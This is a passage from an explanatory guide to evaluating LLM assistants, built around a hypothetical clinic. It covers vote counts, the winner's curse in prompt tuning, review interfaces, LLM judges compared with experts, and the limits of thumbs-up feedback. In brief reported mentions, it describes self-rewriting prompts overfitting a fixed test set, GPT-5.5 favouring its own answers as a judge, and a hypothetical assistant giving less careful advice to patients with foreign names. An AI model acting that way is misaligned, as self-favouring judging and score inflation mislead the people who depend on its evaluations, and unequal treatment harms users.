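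Model A received 37.0% of the overall votes, Model C 35.9% and Model B 27.1%. Model A led on content, and Model C was slightly ahead on format. There were at most 3,853 votes, so Model A's overall lead of 1.1 points over Model C could easily be chance. The votes support dropping Model B but do not settle the choice between the other two. The researchers mention shuffling the order of responses only for a later round, so position may also have affected the result.

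All nine voters chose the same response to a question about T-Mobile US's profit margin, but ten other professionals later rated it 5.7 out of 10 on average, where 5 meant adequate.

Ling and colleagues write that votes can inform the choice of model and prompt, but they do not report making such a choice. They also compared no prompts, since each model received only the question. The comments are more useful than the votes for writing a prompt. In the pilot round, participants most often asked for better section headings, more summaries or tables, and sources, all of which a developer can request in the standing instructions. A language model that the researchers used to analyse the comments also recommended changes to the prompt.

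They also had a language model rewrite the responses, using either the comments or just the votes. For the 50 questions where voters agreed most, 100 other professionals rated the winning response and its two rewrites without knowing which was which. The originals averaged 6.87 out of 10, the rewrites based on comments 7.33 and those based on votes 7.29. The difference between the two kinds of rewrite was negligible, although the researchers had expected the comments to help more than the votes.

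Responses that had originally scored 9 or 10 lost 2.2 points on average when rewritten. Some of that drop would be expected even if rewriting made no difference, because exceptionally high scores are often partly due to chance in the ratings. But a change that improves weak responses may also make good ones worse, so a team that revises a prompt should reread both the responses that used to pass and those that failed.

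### Choosing and tuning on the same responses

Luck also inflates the score of a winning candidate. Some candidates happen to suit the prompts in the batch, and the one with the highest score is likely to be among them. Fang and colleagues warn researchers who choose among prompts about this effect, known as the winner's curse. A formula from Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, gives its approximate size. If *K* candidates are equally good and all answer the same *n* prompts, the winner's pass rate will be too high by an average of

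$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{d}{2n}}$$

where *d* is the share of prompts on which two candidates get different verdicts, and *κ* is the average value of the highest of *K* random draws from a standard normal distribution. For the twelve candidates the clinic might have started with, *κ* is about 1.63. If *d* is 15%, the winner will look about 4.5 points better than it is after 100 prompts, and about 1.4 points better after 1,000.

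The problem can get worse when a team keeps revising a prompt and checking it on the same questions. Hu and Tang had models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping a new version whenever it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on questions not used in the process when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites were real improvements.

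Those experiments used mostly small models and automatic scoring, but a developer who edits a prompt, rereads responses to the same inputs and keeps the edit if the responses look better does much the same thing. One of the practitioners Beekman observed wanted to change the prompt and rerun only the example that had gone badly. That is a sensible way to check a fix, but it cannot show whether the new prompt is better overall. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found in tests that correcting the inflated score could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

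To avoid this, the clinic might set aside 200 of its prompts at random before any tuning starts, keep them out of the fine-tuning data and let nobody read responses to them until the developers have chosen a winner. The doctor then marks the winner's responses to those prompts, mixed with the baseline's and with the version names hidden. Her marks give a fair estimate of the improvement, but if they differ between the two versions on 15% of the prompts, the margin of error is still about five percentage points either way.

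Held-out prompts work only once for this purpose. If the doctor finds a fault in the new responses and the developers change the instructions to fix it, the revised version's score on the same prompts is no longer unbiased. The clinic can keep those prompts to check whether old faults have returned, but it needs fresh ones for the next decision.

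## Screens and AI assistants that help people read more

Every new decision needs new prompts, so the clinic's doctor may have several hundred more responses to read each time. Some software arranges the full text so differences between responses stand out. Other software has a language model summarise or grade the responses first, so a person needs to read only some of them.

### Displays that keep the full text

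Gero and colleagues designed a display that shows every word of every response. It extends ChainForge, an open-source program that sends prompts to several models and collects the responses. The responses appear in a grid, and the reader chooses what the rows and columns represent. The clinic's doctor could give each candidate a column and each patient question a row, so that both candidates' responses to a question appear side by side.

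The grid has an optional "exact matches" setting that colours phrases several responses share. The program finds the longest run of words common to each pair of responses, splits any run that crosses the end of a sentence and discards runs of fewer than three words. It ranks the rest by length and by how many responses contain them, then colours up to twelve. A screen full of colour means the model keeps repeating itself, though many matches are stock phrases such as "However, it is important to note".

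The "unique words" setting picks out what is distinctive about each response. It uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which in its usual form gives a word the score

$$f \times \ln\frac{N}{n}$$

where *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the response, *N* is the number of responses and *n* is the number that contain the word. In a set of 50, a word that occurs twice in one response and nowhere else scores 2 × ln 50, or about 7.8. A word that occurs in all 50 scores zero. The display highlights the five highest-scoring words in each response. One participant, who had asked a model for business ideas, used them to see quickly what each idea was about.

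### Grouping similar sentences

Gero and colleagues also devised a method called Positional Diction Clustering, which finds sentences that play the same part in different responses. Suppose candidate A gives two responses to a question about a sprained ankle, and candidate B gives one:

- A: "Rest the ankle for two days. See a doctor if you cannot walk."
- A: "Rest the ankle for three days. See a doctor if you cannot stand."
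- B: "Rest the ankle for two days. Take ibuprofen with food."

The program splits the responses into sentences and puts each sentence in a group of its own. For every pair of sentences *X* and *Y*, it then calculates how much of their wording overlaps:

$$s = \frac{|X \text{ in } Y| + |Y \text{ in } X|}{|X| + |Y|}$$

The numerator is the number of words in each sentence that also occur in the other, added together, and the denominator is the total number of words in both. A's two opening sentences have six words each and share five, so *s* is 10/12, or about 0.83. A's first warning and B's sentence about ibuprofen share no words, so *s* is 0.

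The program also measures how close the two sentences are to the same relative position in their responses. If *p* is this second measure, the program considers merging their groups only when

$$1.5s + p > 1.2$$

If *p* is 1 for sentences in the same position, A's two openings score 2.25 and can merge. The warning and the ibuprofen sentence both come last, but they score only 1.0 and stay separate. The program goes through the pairs in order, starting with the most similar wording. It merges two groups only if at least 70% of the sentences in the new group come from different responses, so that one repetitive response can't fill a group.

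In the grid, sentences in the same group have the same colour. An interleaved display instead takes the responses apart and lists the sentences group by group, in roughly the order in which they occurred. It greys out each word that matches the word in the same place on the line above. Italics stand for grey here:

| Group | Candidate | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Rest the ankle for two days. |
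| 1 | B | *Rest the ankle for two days.* |
| 1 | A | *Rest the ankle for* three *days.* |
| 2 | A | See a doctor if you cannot walk. |
| 2 | A | *See a doctor if you cannot* stand. |
| 3 | B | Take ibuprofen with food. |

The doctor can see at once that B's response leaves out when to see a doctor. But the method compares words, not meanings, so it could group a sentence containing a dangerous dose with nearly identical safe ones. The grid would show them all in the same colour, and one participant said they stopped reading a sentence once they saw it matched earlier ones. The interleaved display leaves the changed word in black, which makes the error easier to spot, but it removes the context. A participant examining possible trademark confusion needed the surrounding sentences to understand each one.

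### An experiment with 24 students

Gero and colleagues tested the display on 24 graduate students. Each student did two kinds of task, once with the new display and once with a plain list divided into collapsible groups.

In the first task, students chose the best of nine rewritten emails and edited it. The display made no measurable difference to how long they took or how willing they were to send the result. Nine short emails are easy to read in full, and all the students rated their final email highly whichever display they used.

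In the second task, students had ten minutes to list as many differences as possible between 25 responses from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. The responses gave advice on skimming a book or preparing for an exam. Students listed more differences with the new display (*p* < 0.01) and worked for an average of 9.7 minutes, compared with 8.8 with the list. Students who worked longer tended to find more, so the display may have helped partly by keeping them interested. Gero and colleagues do not report the average number of differences found, so it is hard to judge the size of the benefit.

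They also counted differences without checking whether each one was correct or important. The students did not have to choose a model, and nobody tested whether the display would have helped them choose better. A doctor looking for one unsafe sentence has a different task from a student listing every contrast in tone and content, and uses knowledge the students did not need. The experiment is good evidence that layout helps people compare dozens of similar texts, but it provides little evidence about whether experts would catch more of the dangerous faults.

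In eight separate case studies, participants brought tasks from their own work. The sentence groups did not help a writer whose poems and stories varied so much that nothing matched. Long responses produced more groups than the display had distinct colours. Even people who wanted to read hundreds of responses sometimes preferred to see a few at a time. Nobody tried the display with 1,000 responses.

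Some teams will need a review screen built for their own material. The clinic's screen might show the conversation as the patient saw it, with the relevant leaflet alongside and a box for the doctor's note. *NeMo-Inspector* (Gitman, Gitman and Bakhturina, 2025) describes a ready-made tool for reviewing mathematics and code. The tool displays formulas properly, lets people label or edit responses, and can sort questions by how often a model repeats its most common answer. If a model gives the same answer in nearly all of 50 attempts and that answer is marked wrong, the question or the answer key may be at fault.

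Gitman and colleagues used the tool to clean a set of mathematics problems, and the share of poor-quality samples fell from 46.99% to 19.51%. They measured this on small samples of problems that the model had answered incorrectly. Nobody cleaned the same problems without the tool, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the tool.

### Summaries of a judge's reasons

Developers who use an LLM judge to compare two models may learn that one won 56% of the time, but not why. *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that Google built to help them find out. It takes a set of prompts, both models' responses, and the judge's ratings and reasons. Another language model condenses the reasons into short points and proposes themes, such as "is more concise". The screen shows how often each theme favoured each model, which kinds of prompt each model won, and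 which phrases one model used much more than the other. The full responses appear beside these summaries.

More than 400 people at Google used the tool in its first three months. The only study of its use observed six of them and did not measure whether they found more faults or made better decisions, but it shows how summaries can lead people back to the text. One participant noticed that a model had an unusually high win rate on one kind of prompt. The judge's reasons often mentioned conciseness, so the participant counted the words in the responses and found some that were too short to be useful.

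EvaluLLM, an IBM prototype, lets users check an LLM judge against their own choices. The user supplies a prompt, some data, several models and a description of a good response. The judge compares the models' responses in pairs, and the tool ranks the models by how often they win. The user then chooses the best responses from a sample without seeing which model wrote them, and the tool shows how often the user and the judge agree.

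In *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) had eight professionals try EvaluLLM on news headlines. The participants were data scientists and engineers who had evaluated models before, not journalists. The study gathered their opinions and did not measure whether the tool saved time or improved their choices. One participant struggled because he had to define his criteria before seeing any headlines. Others wanted a result for each criterion, because a single win rate did not show whether a model had won on accuracy or style.

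*MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user start with examples instead. The user drags responses into groups, and a language model suggests criteria that might explain the grouping. It then breaks each criterion into specific checks, with examples that pass and fail. The design came from a study in which six people read 50 exchanges with a hospital intake chatbot. They could easily pick out bad responses but had trouble explaining what was wrong with them. Two of them valued sympathy, while a third considered it a waste of time. They saw only an early design of the tool, so their comments cannot show whether the finished version produces better criteria.

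### Grading fragments instead of whole responses

A single score can hide the reason for a judge's verdict. For example, a model's explanation for a child might describe immune cells as shooting germs with "microscopic guns", which makes it more engaging but may be unsuitable for the child's age. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that separates such judgments. The user supplies prompts, responses and criteria. For each criterion, a language model picks out the relevant fragments of a response, describes what each one does, and marks it as good or bad. The tool then groups fragments that do similar things, even if worded differently, and plots them on a map. The user can click on a group to check whether the judge rated similar fragments consistently.

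Ten people who had worked with language models did one task with Evalet and another with a version that gave each response one overall score and explanation. They had 15 minutes to find problems in a model's horror stories or advertisements and in the judge's assessments of them.

| Average per person | Fragments | Whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| Problems found in the judge's assessments | 3.4 | 2.3 |
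| Problems found in the model's responses | 2.7 | 3.6 |

The first difference is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.04), but the second could be (*p* = 0.09). Evalet helped people check the judge, but there is no sign that it helped them find more faults in the responses. Participants were more confident that they could fix the faults they found with it (5.1 out of 7, against 3.0), though some said they lost sight of a response's overall structure. For the clinic, a tool like this would be better at finding a bad sentence than at showing that a warning was missing or came too late.

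### Deriving scores from comparisons

Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, start from comparisons instead of a list of criteria. The user of their tool, Attune, supplies a set of texts, a description of the scoring task and a scale, such as 1 to 4. A language model compares some of the possible pairs and gives reasons for its verdicts, which the tool merges into a list of criteria. Attune then looks for the scores that contradict the verdicts as little as possible:

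$$\min \sum_k w_k v_k$$

Here *v* is 1 if the scores contradict verdict *k* and 0 otherwise. The weight *w* is twice as large for a tie as for a win.

Suppose the model prefers response X to Y, and both to Z. On a scale of 1 to 3, scores of 3, 2 and 1 match all three preferences. If the doctor then gives Y a 3, X can no longer score higher than Y. Attune keeps the doctor's score and allows that one contradiction. It also writes rules that describe the texts with each score, and the user can edit the rules, add criteria or ask for a different spread of scores.

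Chopra and colleagues tested whether Attune makes better use of such feedback than software that automatically rewrites a scoring prompt. Both methods received the same simulated feedback, and the researchers counted how often their scores matched experts' scores exactly. The results for 86 simulated casualties and 500 student essays were:

| Feedback | Casualties: prompt | Casualties: Attune | Essays: prompt | Essays: Attune |
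|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 60% | 12% | 18% |
| One example per score | 46% | 63% | 31% | 43% |
| The correct spread of scores | 44% | 58% | 46% | 61% |
| Written scoring rules | 78% | 86% | 41% | 58% |

Attune also led by 2 to 12 percentage points on a third set, which contained product search results. Written rules made the biggest difference for the casualties, which suggests that experts' knowledge of the task mattered at least as much as the scoring method. Even with those rules, Attune gave about one in seven casualties the wrong score. These tests used GPT-4.1, so a newer language model might do better.

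Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation then used Attune and rated the quality of its scores at 4 out of 5 on average. None of them tried another method for comparison. An emergency surgeon noticed that blood loss is more serious in children and added age to the criteria. Chopra and colleagues warn that Attune can find only criteria that are reflected in the texts. If none of the clinic's responses mentioned warning signs, Attune would have no basis for including that criterion, and a doctor would have to add it.

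### LLM judges compared with experts

An LLM judge could take over more of the reading if its verdicts were as good as an expert's. Experts often disagree, so a fair test is whether the judge agrees with them as well as they agree with one another. In *InsightPro* (November 2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities without knowing which system had produced them. The average correlation was 0.57 between experts and 0.59 between the experts and GPT-6 Astra. The model matched this level of agreement on every quality except soundness, which the experts also found hardest to agree on. Weaker models agreed with the experts less, with a correlation as low as 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B.

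*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a similar result for the older GPT-5.5. When comparing pairs of research reports, the model agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. There were only ten pairs, so the difference could easily be chance.

A high correlation with expert scores does not make a judge's pass-or-fail decisions reliable. A judge that scored every idea two points higher than the experts did would correlate perfectly with them, but it would pass many more ideas at the same threshold. The higher scores would not change a ranking, but they could lead a clinic to accept unsafe responses that it must reject.

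The results in medicine are less encouraging. Feng and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the pairs of answers that their physicians had compared. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which of the four systems was best, but not about the order of the other three. On a scale from −1 (reverse order) to 1 (same order), average agreement was 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last.

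With only four systems to rank, swapping two of them changes these figures a lot, and the physicians had rated Gemini and Claude almost equally on accuracy. The judges also had no training or examples for the task. OpenEvidence, which makes the top-ranked system, ran the survey and emailed it to 12,000 physicians, of whom only 149 completed it. Even so, GPT-5.5's preference for its own answers is a good reason not to have a model judge its own answers.

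Using several LLM judges does not reliably bring verdicts closer to those of experts. The combined verdict of Feng and colleagues' three models had an average agreement of −0.07 with the physicians. Judges that agree with each other may also share the same mistakes. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), the older open model OLMo 2 32B compared replies to hateful posts. Its average kappa, or agreement beyond chance, was 0.39 with other language models but only 0.11 with experts. However, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a panel of small judges from different model families matched human raters better than one large judge did.

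As of November 2026, the best models can agree with experts on some tasks about as well as experts agree with one another. Nobody has shown that this holds for every subject or for rare, dangerous faults, so a team has to check this for its own product.

### What automation can save

Automated screening can help even when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the clinic has 2,000 traces, 40 of which contain a dangerous fault. A judge or agent that catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound traces will flag 36 dangerous traces and 98 sound ones. The doctor can find those 36 by reading 134 traces, whereas she would expect to find fewer than three in 134 traces chosen at random. An agent that looks for more examples of faults she has already noted can save time in the same way.

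The judge's raw count would still be misleading, because it flagged 6.7% of traces and only 2% have the fault. If the clinic knows how often the judge is right, it can correct the figure:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.067 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.02$$

Sensitivity is the share of faulty traces that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound traces that it passes. The clinic can measure both only by comparing the judge's verdicts with a doctor's. If the doctor has labelled just ten faulty traces and the judge flagged nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. The clinic therefore needs labels for many faulty traces, which are the hardest to find.

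A judge can agree with people on most responses without finding any faults. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) tested a judge on 105 responses from recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. One question was whether each response described its contents accurately. The judge passed all 105, while the researchers considered three inaccurate. The judge therefore agreed with the researchers on 102 responses, or 97%, but its kappa was zero. As models improve and faults become rarer, a judge that passes everything will agree with people more often.

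Reading only the flagged traces won't show what a judge misses. In the clinic's example, four dangerous traces remain among the 1,866 that the judge passed. If the doctor reads 100 of those at random, she has about a 20% chance of seeing any of the four. A random sample can reveal a common fault that the judge misses, but finding a rare one takes a more targeted search. The doctor could collect known examples of the fault from earlier batches, or write questions designed to provoke it, and check whether the judge catches it.

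### When the reader follows the judge

A doctor's labels are a poor check on the judge if she has already seen its verdicts. She may accept a plausible explanation that she would otherwise have questioned, which would inflate their agreement. Schroeder and colleagues found that a language model's suggestions swayed crowdworkers, though the workers' task was not to grade responses.

Evalet's participants showed a similar tendency when they saw a single score for each response. One said that if a response had a score of 100% and the summary seemed reasonable, "I just move on". Others distrusted the scores and ignored the explanations. Seven of the ten used the scores to decide which responses to open, often choosing those with 0% or 100%. The study shows that scores can affect which responses people read even when they distrust the scores, but not how much the judge changed anyone's opinion,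 because Kim and colleagues did not compare the participants with people who saw no scores.

Chopra and colleagues hope that asking people to inspect criteria and approve changes will slow them down enough to think, but they have not tested whether this prevents overreliance. A simpler precaution is to hide the judge's verdicts until the doctor has recorded her own. One LLM Comparator user did this without being asked, covering the column of scores and predicting each one before looking.

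## What a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records

The clinic's doctor can read only a small share of the assistant's responses, even with good software. Patients see all of them and can rate each one with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beneath it. Software can count thousands of these clicks without anyone at the clinic reading anything. But the clinic has to know what each patient was rating, and why, to interpret the total.

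### What users think the buttons are for

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons often appear with no question beside them, so users have to guess what they are rating. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 products with AI features, 32 of which asked users for feedback. The researchers then tested their own feedback form on 13 eBay customers, who imagined a problem with an eBay feature and showed how they would report it. Even when the feature had produced a single item, some customers thought the thumbs were for that item and others thought they were for the whole feature. Interpretations varied even more when a response combined text with recommended products.

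The customers readily used the thumbs to report an unhelpful or irrelevant response. Some who imagined a more serious problem, such as a harmful response, didn't use the thumbs because they saw them as a simple vote. They looked in menus for a way to report the problem, or wanted to tell the chatbot itself. If the clinic's patients did the same, its count of thumbs-down would miss some of the worst failures. The test involved 13 people and imagined problems, so it shows that interpretations differ but not how common each one is.

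The software records each thumbs-up or thumbs-down against one response, but the error may be in another. Suppose the assistant's first response mistakes a feverish two-year-old for a 12-year-old, and its second gives a 12-year-old's dose. The parent notices the mistake only when the fourth response discusses going back to secondary school, and gives that response a thumbs-down. The rating is then attached to a harmless remark about school, while the response with the dangerous dose has no rating.

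### What the company stores

A developer can find the misread age only if the company keeps the conversation along with the click. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when someone clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a consumer version of Claude, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years. It separates the feedback from the user's identity before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations.

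The stored record leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied it into the conversation. If Claude misreported a document from such a service, a reader might see the incorrect summary without the original.

Most of the products that Frik and colleagues studied closely did not tell users whether a vote would send the last prompt or the whole chat. Some sent the vote before showing the privacy notice. But some developers, including some of those interviewed at Microsoft, are not allowed to read customers' conversations and may have only a count of votes to examine.

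### One bit and eight causes

A patient might press thumbs-down because the response:

- made a false statement
- left out a warning
- rightly refused to change a prescription
- sounded cold
- took too long to appear
- was too long to read
- answered a different question
- repeated an error from three turns earlier

Information theory gives a way to measure how little the click reveals about which of these happened. One bit is the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. More generally, if the possible answers have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, learning the answer provides on average

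$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

bits. A two-way click therefore carries at most one bit, and it reaches that maximum only if thumbs-up and thumbs-down are equally common. If 90% of clicks are thumbs-up, the average falls to about 0.47 bits. Telling eight equally likely causes apart takes log₂ 8, or three bits. That is the same as three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the list.

The click provides none of those three bits. If a dissatisfied patient presses the same button whatever the cause, a thumbs-down leaves all eight causes as likely as they were among dissatisfied patients in general. A thousand clicks would give a more precise rate of dissatisfaction but would not show how common each cause was.

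Suppose the clinic's assistant receives 40 thumbs-down in a month, for four reasons:

| Cause | Thumbs-down | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The software retrieved the wrong leaflet | 14 | Correct the search |
| The advice did not suit the child, because the assistant never asked the child's age | 12 | Change the standing instructions |
| The assistant rightly refused to change a prescription | 8 | Keep the refusal and add the pharmacist's number |
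| The response took half a minute to appear | 6 | Use a faster server |

The clinic's developers see only the total of 40. If they blame the standing instructions and tell the assistant to ask more questions, they address at most 12 of the complaints. If they tell it to be more accommodating, the eight complaints about refusals may disappear, but the assistant will become dangerous. They need about 1.9 more bits per click, on average, to identify the cause of each complaint.

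The total can also stay the same when the assistant improves. If the developers fix the search, but 14 more patients than before ask for a change of prescription and give the refusal a thumbs-down, next month's total will again be 40.

Other records can supply the missing information. A server log would show which six responses were slow without anyone reading them, and a doctor who opened the other 34 conversations could probably sort most of them in an afternoon. The thumbs-down would help her find those conversations, but she would have to read them to learn what went wrong.

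### What product teams found

Six of the nineteen practitioners interviewed by van der Maden and colleagues questioned how useful thumbs and similar simple ratings were. One worked on legal research software, which can fail in very specific ways, and said simple signals could not show which failure had occurred. A lawyer's thumbs-down could mean, for example, that the software had invented a case, cited one that a higher court had since overturned, or missed the most important one. Developers would need to look at a different part of the system for each of these failures.

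Another practitioner described adding a menu that listed the reasons for dissatisfaction the team most expected. A menu of eight could in principle supply the missing three bits, but only if the team has thought of the right reason and the user can recognise it. Frik and colleagues found menus with options such as "being lazy" and "overactive refusal", and eBay staff had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". Customers doubted that they could judge whether something broke copyright or privacy law.

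A finer scale still does not record the reason for a rating. A five-star rating can carry up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, but those bits only describe how satisfied the user was. One of the practitioners said that it is very hard to improve the product if an evaluation ends in a score of 4.6 out of ten and nobody knows what caused it.

A thumbs-up can be just as hard to interpret. In the test of a car's voice system, the user was delighted by what the engineers saw as a bug, so a button would probably have recorded a success. The team learned about the disagreement because it had asked people to think aloud while using the system. The engineers could then ask whether their own idea of correct behaviour was too narrow or the tester had missed a real mistake, questions that a count of thumbs-up would have given them no reason to raise.

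### Satisfaction and correctness

Users can also be fairly satisfied with an answer that they suspect is wrong. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 599 US adults. Each participant read 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance, with answers that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance. Some answers were correct and others were deliberately false, such as one saying that lawyers may sometimes bend the truth to protect their clients. Four of the five groups also saw the model decline to answer two or four questions, with or without a reason.

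Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. In the groups that saw refusals, the averages were:

| Response | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3.8 |
| False answer | 3.0 |
| Refusal with a reason, 2 in 18 | 1.9 |
| Refusal with a reason, 4 in 18 | 1.4 |
| Refusal without a reason | 1.2 |

Participants rated the false answers about 0.8 points lower for accuracy than the correct ones, but they still preferred a false answer to no answer. On these averages, a guess with a probability *q* of being right would get a satisfaction score of about 3.0 + 0.8*q*. Even if every guess were wrong, that score would be higher than the score for any kind of refusal.

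However, participants who had seen the assistant refuse four times out of 18 did not rate it significantly lower overall than those who had never seen it refuse. A team that added up reactions to individual responses could therefore conclude that refusals were damaging the product, even though most users thought no less of it.

The participants rated answers on a scale rather than with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and they had not asked the questions themselves. Someone about to act on the answer might appreciate an honest refusal more. The experiment still gives a clear reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of correctness, and two smaller findings support this. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) reports that the percentage of factually correct sentences, as estimated by software, poorly predicted people's overall satisfaction with a conversation. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*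 (2025), users' explicit ratings were more lenient than the opinions they expressed in interviews and correlated only weakly with them.

### What a user cannot rate

Users who lack the relevant knowledge may not notice an error. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. When the model gave an answer without an explanation or sources, participants agreed with it 78.2% of the time if it was wrong and 67.2% if it was right. They also spent slightly less time on the questions it got wrong. The paper attributes this reversal to the deliberately difficult questions, so it is unlikely to hold for questions in general. But patients often consult a clinic about things they find difficult.

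In an earlier study of medical advice, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), lay readers also rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and satisfactory as doctors' answers.

Omissions are harder to notice because no false sentence makes the patient suspicious. In the clinic's trial, the assistant advised a patient with a sudden severe headache to rest and did not mention emergency care. The patient might well have pressed thumbs-up and followed the advice. The doctor failed the response because she knew which warning was missing.

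Some responses harm people who are not in the conversation. Suppose a woman with chickenpox asks whether she can visit a pregnant friend, and the assistant says she can if she feels well enough. Chickenpox can be dangerous in pregnancy, but the friend never sees the response and can't rate it, while the woman who asked will probably be pleased with it.

Users who see only their own conversations also can't detect unequal treatment. If the assistant gave shorter, less careful advice to patients with foreign names, each patient would see a plausible response and have nothing to compare it with. Two of the artist-researchers Gero and colleagues interviewed looked for this kind of fault by comparing how a model treated heterosexual and homosexual couples. They needed a set of responses chosen for that comparison.

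### Why an expert's pass or fail is different

Experts often give yes-or-no verdicts too, as the clinic doctor does for each failure category. If she wrote only "fail" on a response, her mark would contain no more information than a patient's thumbs-down and would be no better for choosing a repair, which could involve any part of the system. It could still help the clinic choose between two candidates, since that choice has only two possible outcomes. The founder with a thousand printed responses used such marks this way.

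The doctor's verdict is more useful because she answers a stated question, such as whether the response names the symptoms for which this patient should go to urgent care. A "fail" therefore has one meaning, whereas patients who press thumbs-down may each be answering a different question. If the doctor answers three such questions about each response, her marks can distinguish up to eight combinations of faults.

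The clinic also decides which responses she reads. If she marks every response in a random batch, the share that fail estimates the assistant's failure rate. The 40 thumbs-down can't be used this way because patients decide whether to click. She is trained to recognise a wrong dose or a missing warning, and she writes down what was wrong. A developer can see what to change from a note like "Gives a dose without asking the child's weight", whereas Anthropic observes that users rarely explain why something failed.

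Experts lose much of this advantage if a team asks them a vague question. Asking an expert whether a final answer was helpful often reveals too little about what went wrong, according to hamel.dev. The site suggests showing a clinician the evidence for each claim so that they can correct a specific one. Anthropic describes a good test task as one on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict. The clinic's two doctors disagreed, but the clinic can read their notes, ask them why and rewrite the criterion. It can seldom ask a patient why they pressed thumbs-down once they have closed the page.

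## Who presses the buttons and how that skews the score

People who use a chat product leave most responses unrated. Whether a patient clicks depends partly on how pleased or annoyed the patient is, so the share of thumbs-up among the clinic's ratings can be far from the share of patients who were satisfied.

### How often people click

*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports high click rates for BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that Meta opened to US adults in August 2022. By mid-November, 31% of its users had pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 19% of conversations contained at least one click. Far fewer individual messages were rated: across all conversations, users liked 2.26% of the bot's messages and disliked 2.20%. The paper's text gives 2.6% for likes, but that figure excludes conversations with many offensive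 messages. Conversations with any clicks had two or three on average, so people who click a lot have more influence on the total.

Users of newer products rate responses less often. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) sampled 372 Google developers who had each made more than ten requests to a coding assistant between March and May 2025. These developers rated about 200 of 36,000 responses. Nam and colleagues think few developers gave ratings because they had little reason to interrupt their work.

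*UXBench* (2026) reports 65 dislikes in 40,000 conversations with an AI assistant, or about one in 600. Users typed a complaint into the chat about three times as often. Meta's love reactions, which can express only approval, are also rare, at about 0.1%.

| Product | Period or publication date | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | August–November 2022 | Users who clicked | 31% |
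| BlenderBot 3 | August–November 2022 | Conversations with a click | 19% |
| BlenderBot 3 | August–November 2022 | Messages with a click | about 4.5% |
| Google's coding assistant | March–May 2025 | Conversations with a click | 2% |
| Google's coding assistant | March–May 2025 | Responses with a click | 0.6% |
| Assistant in UXBench | June 2026 | Dislikes per conversation | 0.16% |

With only 200 clicks, a thumbs-up share near one half has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Collecting more clicks reduces that margin, but if annoyed people click more often than contented ones, the share will be biased even with a million clicks.

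### BlenderBot 3's clicks compared with crowdworkers' ratings

Meta also paid crowdworkers to rate samples of BlenderBot 3's messages as good or bad. Three people rated each message, and the majority decided its rating. The crowdworkers rated 83% of the messages as good, although only about half of users' clicks were thumbs-up.

| User's reaction | Share that crowdworkers rated good |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7% |
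| No click | 82.5% |
| Thumbs-down, "other" | 70.5% |
| Thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 53.2% |
| Thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 45.8% |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 38.4% |

The clicks were informative, since crowdworkers rated liked messages good much more often than disliked ones. But a thumbs-up was weak evidence of quality, because liked messages scored only about seven points higher than messages nobody had clicked on.

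Weighting these ratings by the number of messages in each row shows that users clicked on about 6.8% of the bad messages and 3.3% of the good ones. As a result, only 68% of the messages they clicked on were good by the crowdworkers' standard, compared with 83% of all messages. By the same counts, users gave a thumbs-up to only 48% of the messages they clicked on, because they disliked many that crowdworkers thought were fine. Unequal clicking therefore accounts for about 15 points of the gap between 83% and 48%, and disagreement about quality for about 20.

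The crowdworkers were not necessarily right when they disagreed with users. A user knows what they meant by a question, while an outsider may accept any sensible reply. But some users were trying to provoke the bot. Crowdworkers rated 81% of the messages users had liked as good in conversations with many offensive messages, compared with 92% in ordinary conversations.

### Who gives feedback and who does not

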